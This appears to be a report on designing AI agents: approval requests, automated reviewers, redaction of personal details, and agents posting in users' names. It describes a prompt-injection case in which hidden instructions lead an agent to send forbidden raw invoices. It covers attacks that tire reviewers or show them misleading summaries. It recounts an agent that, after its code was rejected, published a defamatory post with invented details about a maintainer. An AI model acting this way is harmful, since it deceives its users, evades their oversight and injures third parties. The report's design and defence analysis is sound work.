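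Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked her to approve a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Codex could have said in one sentence that it wanted to change one word in one file outside the project folder. It also offered an option to stop asking about the script's editing command. Choosing that option would have approved later edits too, much as "Allow Always" covered more than Robb expected.

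### What more information does to a decision

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far a better approval request can help. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send her external auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the agent is about to send the raw invoices, which she had ruled out.

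Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests in scenarios involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
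| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display quoted the user's restriction, then stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The display didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to decide whether it was one.

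Volunteers approved harmful requests less often with the fullest display than with the plainest, by 30.8 percentage points, while approvals of legitimate requests fell by 5.9 points. They were therefore better at telling the two apart, not simply refusing more. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Hossain and colleagues are less sure that organising the facts helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, they estimate that it cut harmful approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People using either of the two fuller displays approved 7 of 30 harmful requests where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

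The volunteers had no chance to get used to approving everything, because every second request was harmful. Someone whose agent asks fifty reasonable questions a day might soon skip the explanation too. The fullest display also took twice as long to answer as the plainest. By the expected-cost rule, those 17 extra seconds are worthwhile only when the average loss at stake is more than about 55 seconds per request. If one request in 100 is harmful, the harm would have to take up more than an hour and a half of the user's time. A designer should therefore reserve the full display for actions with serious consequences.

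### Rewriting a bad request

The request in the invoice example might look like this in an ordinary product:

> Allow the agent to send report.csv to the auditor?

A better version would say:

> Email report.csv to your external auditor, Dana Reyes (dana@reyesaudit.example)? The file lists every invoice, with supplier names and amounts, which the agent copied from your accounts. Your instruction was "summary totals only". You can't take the file back once it's sent. You can open the file, send only the totals, send this file, or send nothing.

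The new request shows the user what the action will do, what data it will send and to whom, whether she can undo it, and how it relates to her task. It is still short enough to read on a phone.

An approval request should first say, in plain words, what the action will do. The agent shouldn't write this description, because its account of its own actions can be wrong and an attacker could use it to deceive the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that describes possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Instead of relying on the agent's account, Hossain and colleagues' system takes its facts from a separate record of the tools the agent has used and the files it has built.

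Translating a command into plain English isn't always enough, because the same command can do different things in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and records what changes. An AI reviewer then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. On 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool hid something destructive, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. An approval request to a person could use the same kind of record. The method works for files but not for emails, which can't be sent as a test. The software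 can at least check an email's address and trace where the attachment came from.

The request names the recipient and describes the data because the user learns almost nothing from a filename like "report.csv". The most important facts belong near the top because people look at only part of a request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they check which file the request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

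Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether the user can undo an action, and how. This can prevent needless refusals as well as careless approvals. In their survey, 69.2% of practitioners were less willing to let an agent delete files, but a deletion the user can reverse from a backup needs less caution than a permanent one. Users are also less likely to get used to a strong warning if it appears only for irreversible actions.

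Quoting the instruction lets the user compare the action with what she asked for without relying on memory. Of the practitioners, 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, but they can judge the fit only if they can see how the action relates to the task.

A plain "deny" button can be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A user who rejects report.csv may object to that file, or she may not want the auditor to receive anything yet. The rewritten request gives her a separate option for each reason.

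### Letting an automated reviewer decide

A designer can also send most approval requests to an automated reviewer instead of the user. In Claude Code, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

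Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's support pages, the equivalent setting in Claude's browser side panel, "Automatically approve", is also the default.

The main argument for the change is that the reviewer stops more harm than users do. Besides the test with planted commands, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Users had generally chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The reviewer also interrupts very little.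 In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions by its own staff, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted the argument about fatigue on his blog the day after the August announcement. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

A model that reviews an agent's actions is less reliable at judging whether the user wanted a particular action. Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's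 shared history.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether reviewers could tell if an action was permitted, separately from whether they could spot danger. They showed reviewers the same action, such as a refund, with and without valid permission. Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund looks equally harmless whether or not a manager has withdrawn the authority to issue it. But two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly, so a suitable model can follow permissions when someone has written them down. In a larger set of cases, a second reviewer corrected the best model's one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests, so adding reviewers isn't a simple remedy for mistakes.

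A user's unstated wishes are harder to follow. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that better models won't solve this, because the missing information isn't in anything the model can read. Before the keyboard sale, a reviewer could have worked out that a buyer needs an address to collect an item, but not that Robb wanted to be consulted first. They also report that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked users to approve actions and none relied on a model to judge intent instead. Anthropic's change of default has made that finding out of date, but it doesn't affect the argument about missing information.

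Automated review also gives the vendor more say over what an agent may do. Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting a user's permission and supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can change the rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust, but many will presumably keep the defaults. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. Such a rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service and fail to protect someone who never wants to share her passport details.

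The problem matters more as automated review spreads beyond programming. Anthropic's published results are for Claude Code, where most people would agree that wiping a database or leaking a password is harmful. People agree much less about what an agent may tell a relative or a buyer, so the 89% figure may not hold for an agent that handles someone's messages.

Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A personal agent could divide the work similarly, with the reviewer blocking actions that almost nobody would want and the user deciding on those that depend on her wishes.

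## Redacting personal information before it is shared

Sometimes a message that needs the user's approval is fine apart from a few details, so neither "allow" nor "refuse" is the right answer. Redaction means removing or hiding such details before text or an image is shared. An agent can also use abstraction, which replaces a detail with a more general one, such as changing a school's name to "a local school". Both can protect a user from the people who read her message, or from the company whose AI model processes it.

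### From detection to sending

Redaction before sharing takes five steps.

1. The agent detects the personal details in a draft. Names and phone numbers are easy to spot, but a rare job or an exact date can also identify someone.
2. It judges whether the message needs each detail to serve its purpose.
3. It proposes to keep, abstract or remove each one, with a short reason.
4. The user decides. She can accept a proposal, restore the original or write her own version.
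5. The agent sends exactly the version she approved.

The second step is the hardest, because the answer depends on who will read the message and what she wants from them. The first and last steps can fail without her noticing. If the detector runs on a company's servers, the full text leaves her computer before she has removed anything. A black box drawn over words in a PDF may leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it, so the software has to delete the words themselves.

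### A post about unpaid overtime

Suppose a woman wants advice from an online forum about a dispute at work. She writes this draft:

> I'm 34 and one of two respiratory therapists on the night shift at Lakeview Hospital in Duluth, Minnesota. I'm paid by the hour. On 3 March my supervisor, Karen Lindqvist, texted me to stop recording overtime, and I've worked about six unpaid hours a week since. I'm four months pregnant and worried she'll cut my shifts if I complain. What should I do first?

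An agent could make these proposals:

| Detail | Does the advice depend on it? | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the supervisor and the hospital | No | Remove |
| Age | No | Remove |
| Job and shift | Only slightly | Abstract to "at a hospital" |
| Duluth, Minnesota | On the state, because employment law varies | Abstract to "Minnesota" |
| 3 March | Roughly, because complaints can have deadlines | Abstract to "this spring" |
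| Hourly pay, the text message, six hours a week | Yes | Keep |
| Pregnancy | Yes, if she wants advice about retaliation | Keep, but point it out to her |

Light redaction would take out only the two names and the exact date:

> I'm 34 and one of two respiratory therapists on the night shift at a hospital in Duluth, Minnesota. I'm paid by the hour. In early March my supervisor texted me to stop recording overtime, and I've worked about six unpaid hours a week since. I'm four months pregnant and worried she'll cut my shifts if I complain. What should I do first?

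Moderate redaction follows all the proposals in the table:

> I'm paid by the hour at a hospital in Minnesota. This spring my supervisor texted me to stop recording overtime, and I've worked about six unpaid hours a week since. I'm pregnant and worried she'll cut my shifts if I complain. What should I do first?

Strong redaction removes nearly everything specific:

> My manager and I disagree about my pay. What should I do first?

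| Strength | What the post loses | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Almost nothing | Her identity, for anyone who works at the hospital |
| Moderate | Suggestions for help in Duluth, and advice specific to her job | Her state, her industry and her pregnancy; her supervisor can probably recognise her |
| Strong | The law that applies, the written evidence and the risk of retaliation | That she has a job and a disagreement about pay |

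One way to compare the versions is to count how many people each description fits. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a woman in the United States", which fits about 170 million people. Adding that she plays tennis reduces the number to around 11 million. The lightly redacted post fits a handful of therapists in Duluth, and the mention of pregnancy probably narrows that to one. The moderate version probably fits many hundreds of people in Minnesota.

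The supervisor, though, may still recognize the poster from the moderate version, because she knows whom she texted about overtime. Hiding the poster from her would mean removing the text message and the unpaid hours, which are the reason for the post. If the supervisor is the reader the poster fears most, the agent should suggest a private route, such as a lawyer or a union, instead of a vaguer post. The poster's account can also identify her. If she has posted about restaurants in Duluth under the same username, removing the city from this post achieves little.

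### Missing a detail and removing too much

A redaction tool can miss a sensitive detail, which may then reach someone who can harm the user, and she can't take it back. It can also remove a detail she wanted to keep, which can make her message misleading or prevent her from getting the advice she was looking for.

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early redaction tool, a browser extension that checked messages to ChatGPT before the user sent them. It highlighted personal details, and the user could replace each one with a placeholder such as "NAME1", make it more general, or revert the change. On the user's screen, the extension replaced any placeholders in ChatGPT's answer with the original details, so removing a name usually had no drawback for the user.

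Twelve people tried two versions of Rescriber. One used GPT-4o, then among the best models available, and the other used a much smaller model that could run on an ordinary computer. In a separate test on 240 texts, 94% of what each version flagged was personal information, but GPT-4o found 88% of the personal details and the small model only 63%. If misses were independent, GPT-4o would find all ten details in a message containing ten about 28% of the time, and the small model about 1%.

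The twelve participants nevertheless rated the two versions about equally, perhaps because people rarely notice what a detector has missed. One man who did notice a missed detail lost all trust in the tool. The small model also had a privacy advantage, because the GPT-4o version sent the unredacted text to OpenAI for checking, and OpenAI runs ChatGPT, the service the user wanted to keep those details from.

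Abstraction also caused problems. One participant accepted changing "Yonkers, NY" to "a city in NY" because ChatGPT could still suggest places to visit, but another rejected changing "downtown Troy" to "State Park" because that was no longer what she meant. Participants also sometimes misjudged which details mattered. One removed some health information expecting a worse answer, but found the new answer very similar to the old one.

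People who write for other people seem to want to keep much more. In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024), 21 Reddit users reviewed details that a model had flagged in their own posts. Of the 851 flagged details, they agreed that 58% were risky disclosures but changed only 15%. They kept 72% of the details they agreed were risky. They rated the details they kept as especially important to the meaning, and the ones they changed as especially risky.

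A tool that automatically removed everything this model flagged would have taken out nearly six other details for each one the writer chose to change. The interviews date from 2023, and some of the posts were already public, which may have made editing seem pointless. But better detection wouldn't remove the disagreement, because writers who kept a detail they considered risky rarely gave a mistake by the model as their reason.

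A detail is worth removing when the chance that someone will misuse it, multiplied by the harm that would follow, outweighs its value to the message. Because all three vary, one privacy setting for everything a person writes would often be wrong. A therapist who has already left the hospital has less to fear from naming Duluth than one who depends on the job for health insurance. Her lawyer needs the supervisor's name, but people on the forum don't. Some of the Reddit users had already given a false age or location to protect themselves, so a warning about that detail was no use to them.

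### Free editing and suggested edits

People could also redact information themselves, without suggestions from an AI. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested how well that works. In the experiment, a chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews. It asked about their education and current job, then about more sensitive matters, such as whether they had hidden their use of AI.

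Afterwards, 66 people submitted their answers unchanged. Another 62 could edit the transcript freely. The remaining 60 could also edit freely, and a language model underlined personal details and suggested replacing each one with a placeholder or a more general term. They could ignore any suggestion.

| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
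| Change in personal details through editing | None | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

On average, free editing gave people no protection. Fewer than one in five of their edits removed personal information, and some added more. They mostly corrected typing errors or filled in something they had left out. When they wanted to hide a detail, they tended to delete it or type asterisks over it. When people saw suggestions, 41 of the 60 accepted at least one, and nearly all their edits reduced what they disclosed.

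Some participants edited the model's suggestions. When it proposed changing "Bay area" to "a major city", one participant wrote "Northern California" instead. When it proposed replacing a professor's name with "an individual", another wrote "a chemistry professor". A tool that offers only "accept" and "ignore" would not allow these compromises, which keep the useful part of a detail.

Redaction didn't noticeably damage the answers. A language model scored them for relevance, clarity and specificity, and the AI-aided group did about as well as the group that couldn't edit. Li and colleagues report no significant difference between any of the groups. But their confidence intervals for the two editing groups barely overlap, so people who edited freely may have improved their answers slightly by adding missing material.

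Both editing groups felt about equally in control and confident about what they had shared. People who edited freely had no way of knowing they had left nearly everything in.

The experiment counted identifying details but did not test whether someone could work out who a participant was. Every participant in the editing groups agreed to give the researchers the original transcript as well, so few can have been very worried about what it contained. People describing an illness or a crime might accept more suggestions, and the edits might damage their answers more.

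### How little a chatbot needs

When the reader is an AI model, researchers can measure how much it needs to know. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the version of a prompt that discloses the least while still getting a good answer. Data minimisation, the principle of collecting or sharing only what a purpose requires, is part of European privacy law.

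Redaction can keep, generalize or remove each detail in a prompt, so the search for the best version of a prompt with ten details has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, candidates.

1. The software tries removing and abstracting each detail separately, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If both spoil the answer, that detail has to stay.
2. It then hides all the other details as fully as it can and sends that version to the chatbot.
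3. If the answer isn't good enough, it makes new versions by restoring one detail by one step, from removed to abstract or from abstract to exact.
4. A model trained to imitate judgements about privacy puts these versions in order, and the software tries the most private first.
5. The search ends at the first version with an acceptable answer.

For everyday requests, the software put the hidden details back into the new answer, and a second model then judged whether that answer was as good as the answer to the original prompt.

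On 315 real requests to chatbots, the search could remove 85.7% of personal details and replace another 8.6% with more general wording when GPT-5 was answering. The remaining 5.7% had to stay exactly as written. With the smallest of the nine models tested, 69.7% had to stay. The more powerful models handled missing information better, although people may assume that such models should be given a fuller account of their situation.

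Hidden details were also hard for two other models to guess from the rest of the prompt. Depending on the set of prompts, the models recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted details and 2.7% to 7.7% of removed ones. Removing a detail is therefore better than abstracting it when the detail adds nothing to the answer.

This search measures what is possible, but an ordinary user couldn't protect herself with it because it has to send the chatbot her original prompt to get an answer for comparison. A practical tool would have to predict which details matter, and the models did this poorly. When asked directly, they usually disclosed more than the search had found necessary, often by abstracting a detail they could have removed. Newer models may do better, but they would still need a standard of privacy to aim for, and people don't fully share one. In over half the cases where at least five people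 compared two versions of the same prompt, fewer than 80% of them agreed.

The 85.7% doesn't apply to the overtime post either. Software can restore "Lakeview Hospital" in a chatbot's answer, but forum readers see only what she wrote, and they may respond more warmly to a person than to a list of facts. The models that tried to recover details also had only the prompt, whereas her supervisor knows the staff.

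Zhou and colleagues set a minimum standard for the answer and then hide as much personal information as they can while still meeting it. Someone who fears losing her job might instead set a maximum risk and keep as many details as she can without exceeding it. She would sometimes get a worse answer, and a tool designed only around usefulness would not offer her that choice.

### Photographs

Photos can contain details that their owner didn't mean to include. A numbered candle on a birthday cake can give away a child's age, and the view from a window can show where someone lives. *Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) describes an image editor that looks for such details. The user first explains why she wants to share a photo and what worries her. The editor then lists the risks, explains each one and suggests ways to hide the details involved, such as blurring them, covering them or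 replacing them with generated content. It makes only the changes that the user chooses.

Before building it, the researchers watched seven experienced image editors prepare photos for sharing. Editors who chose the same photo often hid different things, depending on who they imagined would see it. Many also used blurring or pixelation because they knew how, even when another method would have hidden the detail better.

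Fifteen people, all students or researchers aged 18 to 31, then tried Imago Obscura on their own photos. Each brought two they had already shared and two they had held back. Their rating of the privacy risk fell by 2.26 points on a five-point scale for the photos they had held back, but hardly changed for the others. On average, they didn't feel that the edits made the photos less suited to their purpose, though several disliked results that looked artificial, and one found that the software had altered her face.

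These ratings show that people felt safer, but nobody tested whether a stranger could still identify a person or place. In a separate technical test, the system identified about 70% of sensitive objects correctly. Monteiro and colleagues consider that good enough for an assistant whose user makes the decisions, and more recent models should do better. A sighted user can check the photo for anything the software missed.

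Blind people can't make that check, and they may also need to send photos to strangers who describe them. In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and visually impaired people about 20 photos containing something sensitive. A researcher described each photo aloud, and participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing it with family, friends and strangers. They then chose a way to hide the sensitive part and rated their comfort again.

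| What the photo showed | Audience | Comfort before hiding it (1 to 7) | Comfort after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the background | Strangers | 4.00 | 6.75 |
| A passport or credit card | Friends | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| A passport or credit card | Strangers | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| An intimate personal moment | Family | 1.00 | 6.75 |
| An intimate personal moment | Friends | 3.75 | 7.00 |

Participants' comfort rose for every kind of photo and every audience, but the median participant was still uncomfortable showing strangers a photo in which a passport or card had been hidden. Participants were also more comfortable showing an intimate moment to friends than to family, so software that assumed relatives were always the safest audience would be wrong.

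For passports and cards, participants gave blurring a median score of 7, the highest possible, and gave 2.5 to masking, which covers the area with a solid shape. The researchers had explained blurring by comparing it to a voice on a bad phone line whose words are impossible to understand. These preferences alone shouldn't decide which method to use, because a weak blur may leave a number readable, while a solid shape hides it completely. A tool should show users how well each method hides the specific item in the photo.

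The ratings also don't account for items the tool might miss, because the researchers had already pointed out what each photo contained. In practice, a blind user would depend on the same software to notice a bank card, hide it and confirm that it was hidden. The software should describe what it found, what it changed and what it couldn't identify. A second model could check the finished photo independently. Das and colleagues also mention ImageAlly, an earlier system that lets a blind person ask a sighted friend to redact a photo, though the friend then sees the original.

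### When a warning stops someone from posting

A warning can do harm if it frightens people out of asking for help. To explore this, a 2026 study by Krsek and colleagues showed 44 Reddit users three short comic strips each. In every strip, a character wanted to post about something sensitive, such as harassment by a former partner or misconduct at work, and a tool estimated how identifiable the draft was. Participants wrote what happened next, producing 132 stories.

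In 87 stories the character edited the post moderately, and in 25 the character decided not to post, deleted existing posts or left Reddit. The warnings made characters more aware of the risk in 98 stories, and in 63 of those they also worried or distressed the characters.

The 25 stories (19%) don't measure how often a real warning would silence someone. Participants were writing fiction about characters who were already afraid, and no group wrote about the same characters without a warning. Some of those characters might have stayed silent anyway. Silence can also be the right decision, since a woman whose former partner is likely to recognise her may be safer asking a friend.

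The objection is strongest when a tool points out a risk but doesn't help the user reduce it. Characters often gave up when they understood the risk but didn't know what to do about it. Others cut so much that they got only generic advice, as the woman with the overtime problem would from her heavily redacted post. Krsek and colleagues therefore recommend that tools suggest new wording that keeps the point of the message, and offer other sources of support when the risk remains high.

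Numbers can lead people to underestimate or overestimate the risk of being identified. When the tool reported that a post fitted 20 people, one participant took this as a 1-in-20 chance of identification and described the character as relieved. Another read a figure of 100 people as the highest possible risk score. A sentence like "these details could narrow you down to about 20 people" is harder to misread. It should also mention who might recognise the user and from which details.

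Timing probably matters too. Li and colleagues offered their suggestions only after the interview, so that warnings wouldn't interrupt people's answers. An agent can likewise let the user finish her draft before it marks anything.

Reassuring people about their privacy may also lead them to share more. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with finer privacy controls disclosed more than people with weaker ones. A tool shouldn't call a post "safe" when it has checked only the text of that post.

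### Silent or suggested redaction

An agent could redact everything itself instead of suggesting redactions. This would save the user work and protect her when she isn't paying attention. None of these experiments compared silent redaction directly with suggestions, so the choice must rest on indirect evidence. The interviews show that people leave in a lot of personal information when nobody prompts them. The Reddit posts show that people also keep many risky details on purpose, and silent redaction would override those decisions.

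Silent redaction, where the agent doesn't stop to ask, is defensible when the purpose of sharing almost never requires the detail and the user has agreed to the rule beforehand. Clear examples are passwords and card numbers in a forum post, and names in a prompt if the software can put them back into the answer. Das and colleagues suggest standing rules of this kind for photos, such as always blurring identity documents, provided that users can see and reverse them. The agent should therefore still record each change and keep the original on the user's device.

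Suggestions are better when a detail carries meaning for another person, because the altered words will appear under the user's name. If an agent changed a user's "four months pregnant" to "unwell", it would protect her privacy but make her say something untrue. Generated content in a photo raises the same problem, since viewers may take it for real. What should be redacted can also change during a conversation. Robb's buyer didn't need Robb's address while they were discussing the price, but would have needed it once Robb had agreed to a visit.

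Suggestions can also cause approval fatigue. The model in the 2024 Reddit study flagged about 40 details per participant, which is too many to ask about one at a time.

A sensible design would combine the two methods. The agent would apply the user's standing rules to secrets such as passwords, then show all its other suggestions together in the finished draft. It could remove names and contact details by default, since people tend to accept whatever requires no action, and leave her story unchanged unless she chose otherwise. If she wasn't available to review the draft, the agent would hold the message. For the overtime post, she would then mainly have to decide whether to mention the pregnancy.

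## Posting and replying in someone's name

Once a draft contains only what the user wants to share, someone has to send it. Suppose a woman restores furniture at home and sells it online. A buyer asks how wide an oak desk is and whether she would take $180 for it. She can choose among five ways to answer him, each giving her agent more authority than the last.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What tends to go wrong | How it shows |
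|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Writes the reply and leaves it for her to send | She sends it unread, or never gets round to it | Drafts go out seconds after she opens them, or buyers wait for days |
| Send after approval | Sends the reply when she allows it | She approves out of habit | She spends no longer on an offer than on a thank-you |
| Send after a delay | Sends the reply unless she cancels it in time | She doesn't see it in time | She cancels some messages by day and none at night |
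| Send within limits | Sends what her rules allow and holds the rest | Harmless messages add up to a harmful one | The log shows no violations, but a buyer knows more than she expected |
| Send freely | Sends whatever it writes | Any mistake reaches the buyer first | She learns of it from the buyer, or not at all |

An agent that can only draft has no tool for sending, so it can't send anything by accident. An agent that sends after the user approves does have that tool, so preventing unwanted posts depends on a permission check and on the user's attention. Neither is fully reliable. Yan's participants, for example, approved public posts about their travels.

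An agent that requires approval holds a message until the user answers, while one that uses a delay sends it unless she stops it in time. If she looks at her phone every two hours, a 30-minute delay gives her a one-in-four chance of seeing the message before it goes out, and the chance is close to zero while she sleeps. A designer can pause the countdown overnight, but delays are still best for messages she would only mildly regret sending.

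Limits can cover the audience, the topic, the recipients, the number of messages per day and the facts the agent may state. Software can enforce limits on recipients and message counts, but a model has to judge topics and facts, and it can judge each message correctly and still miss a problem that arises from several messages together. For example, on Monday a seller's agent might give a buyer the name of her street for pickup, and on Thursday it might explain a slow reply by saying she is away until Sunday. She may have allowed the agent to share both facts, but a stranger who has both can infer that her house is empty.

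### Feeling like the author

A user who checks every message may still not feel that she wrote it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, on text that an AI had written for the participants. Participants didn't consider themselves the text's owners or authors, yet they refrained from publicly naming the AI as the author. Personalising the text didn't change this, but having more influence over it increased people's sense of ownership.

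An agent trained on the seller's old messages may therefore sound like her without making her feel that the words are hers. Asking her first whether she wants to haggle or hold firm would probably strengthen that feeling more than an approval button would.

People are also reluctant to credit human ghostwriters. When participants believed that a human rather than an AI had written the text, they were more likely to see the writer as its owner, and the gap between who owned the text and who got the credit was larger. People have long put their names to speeches and letters that others wrote. The experiments were small and predate agents that post by themselves, so they don't show how people feel about messages posted in their name that they never saw.

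### Clones and the people who meet them

A social media clone is an AI built from a person's own data that posts and replies as that person would. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed eight clone designs to 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn in 38 interviews. One design commented on friends' posts to keep the user active, another turned down invitations, and a third wrote posts about trending topics.

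Fourteen participants imagined owning a clone. Six of them each recruited three friends, and these 18 people considered the designs as someone who would talk to a friend's clone. They also chatted for five minutes with a simple clone of the participant who had recruited them, which the researchers had made by giving GPT-4 samples of that participant's messages.

Ten of the 14 prospective owners liked the idea of keeping up with people with less effort. Six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased if someone kept up with them this way, and one said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. The researchers didn't ask everyone the same question, so these counts are only a rough guide. But they point to a conflict that an owner could easily overlook, since the effort she saves is part of what her friends value.

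Authenticity was the most prominent worry. Participants objected to the trending-topics design because it could publicly attribute opinions to a person about things she knew nothing about. Some also expected to become more suspicious of everyone online, including people who didn't use clones.

Several participants thought they would start to behave more like their clones. Some expected to copy the clone's habits that other people had liked, and some expected to feel they had to match what people were used to. One wondered whether they would still be themselves. These are only predictions, since nobody in the study had lived with a clone, and the participants were all under 35. They are still plausible, because if the agent has been cheerful and prompt with buyers for a month, the furniture seller may feel obliged to be the same when she takes over.

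The interviews also suggest that a user can't rely on complaints to find her agent's mistakes. Prospective owners said they would take the blame for a clone's error and apologise in person, but their friends would mostly let small errors pass and would raise a serious one mainly with someone close to them. Yet people who don't know the user well are the most likely to take the clone's words as hers. One clone named *The Room* as the worst film its owner had seen. The friend chatting with it knew the owner had never watched the film, but a new colleague would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

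Tone can also go wrong without the user noticing. A participant pointed out that a clone trained on chats with a childhood friend might write in the same style to a colleague the user met a week ago. A user who lets an agent send messages on its own should therefore read a random sample of them, mainly from conversations with people she barely knows. If 5% of the messages misrepresent her, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

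### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

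The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and personal information and published a blog post that attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He worried less about human readers than about an employer's AI finding the post and reporting that he was a bigot. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

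The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published extracts from the operator's statement in a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, propose fixes and respond to comments. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, so the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

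The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. It ran for six days after the attack appeared.

The text file that defined the agent's persona described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and support free speech. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down first appeared.

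### How small permissions added up

If the operator's account is right, nobody decided to let the agent publish accusations against a named person. The operator meant the blog for progress reports and the instruction to respond for comments on code, and most of the persona seems intended to get blunt answers. But the publishing tool accepted text on any subject and the instruction to respond left the operator out of the exchange, so the agent could in effect send anything to anyone, about anyone. The persona also made a public counter-attack a likely reaction to rejection.

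The rule against being an "asshole" arguably forbade the post, but it was only an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. A firmer limit would have been easy to build. The operator wanted a readable record of the agent's work, and since nobody else needed to read it, a private log would have been enough. If the blog had to be public, software could have held any post that named a person until the operator had read it.

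Shambaugh can't verify the statement. Taken literally, one line has the operator telling the agent what to say, though the context suggests a missing "not". He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. As evidence for the first possibility, he cites a continuous 59-hour run of activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. In the other two cases, a person chose to publish the attack, so the persona file explains much less.

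A similar episode on Wikipedia makes it more plausible that loose permissions added up. According to its own blog, which Gizmodo quotes, an agent called TomWikiAssist had instructions to edit the encyclopedia, but it chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. After an editor blocked it, the agent published complaints about its treatment. The blog is weak evidence, but here too the agent had permission for an activity, and nobody seems to have limited which subjects it could write about or whom it could address.

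### Telling the person at the other end

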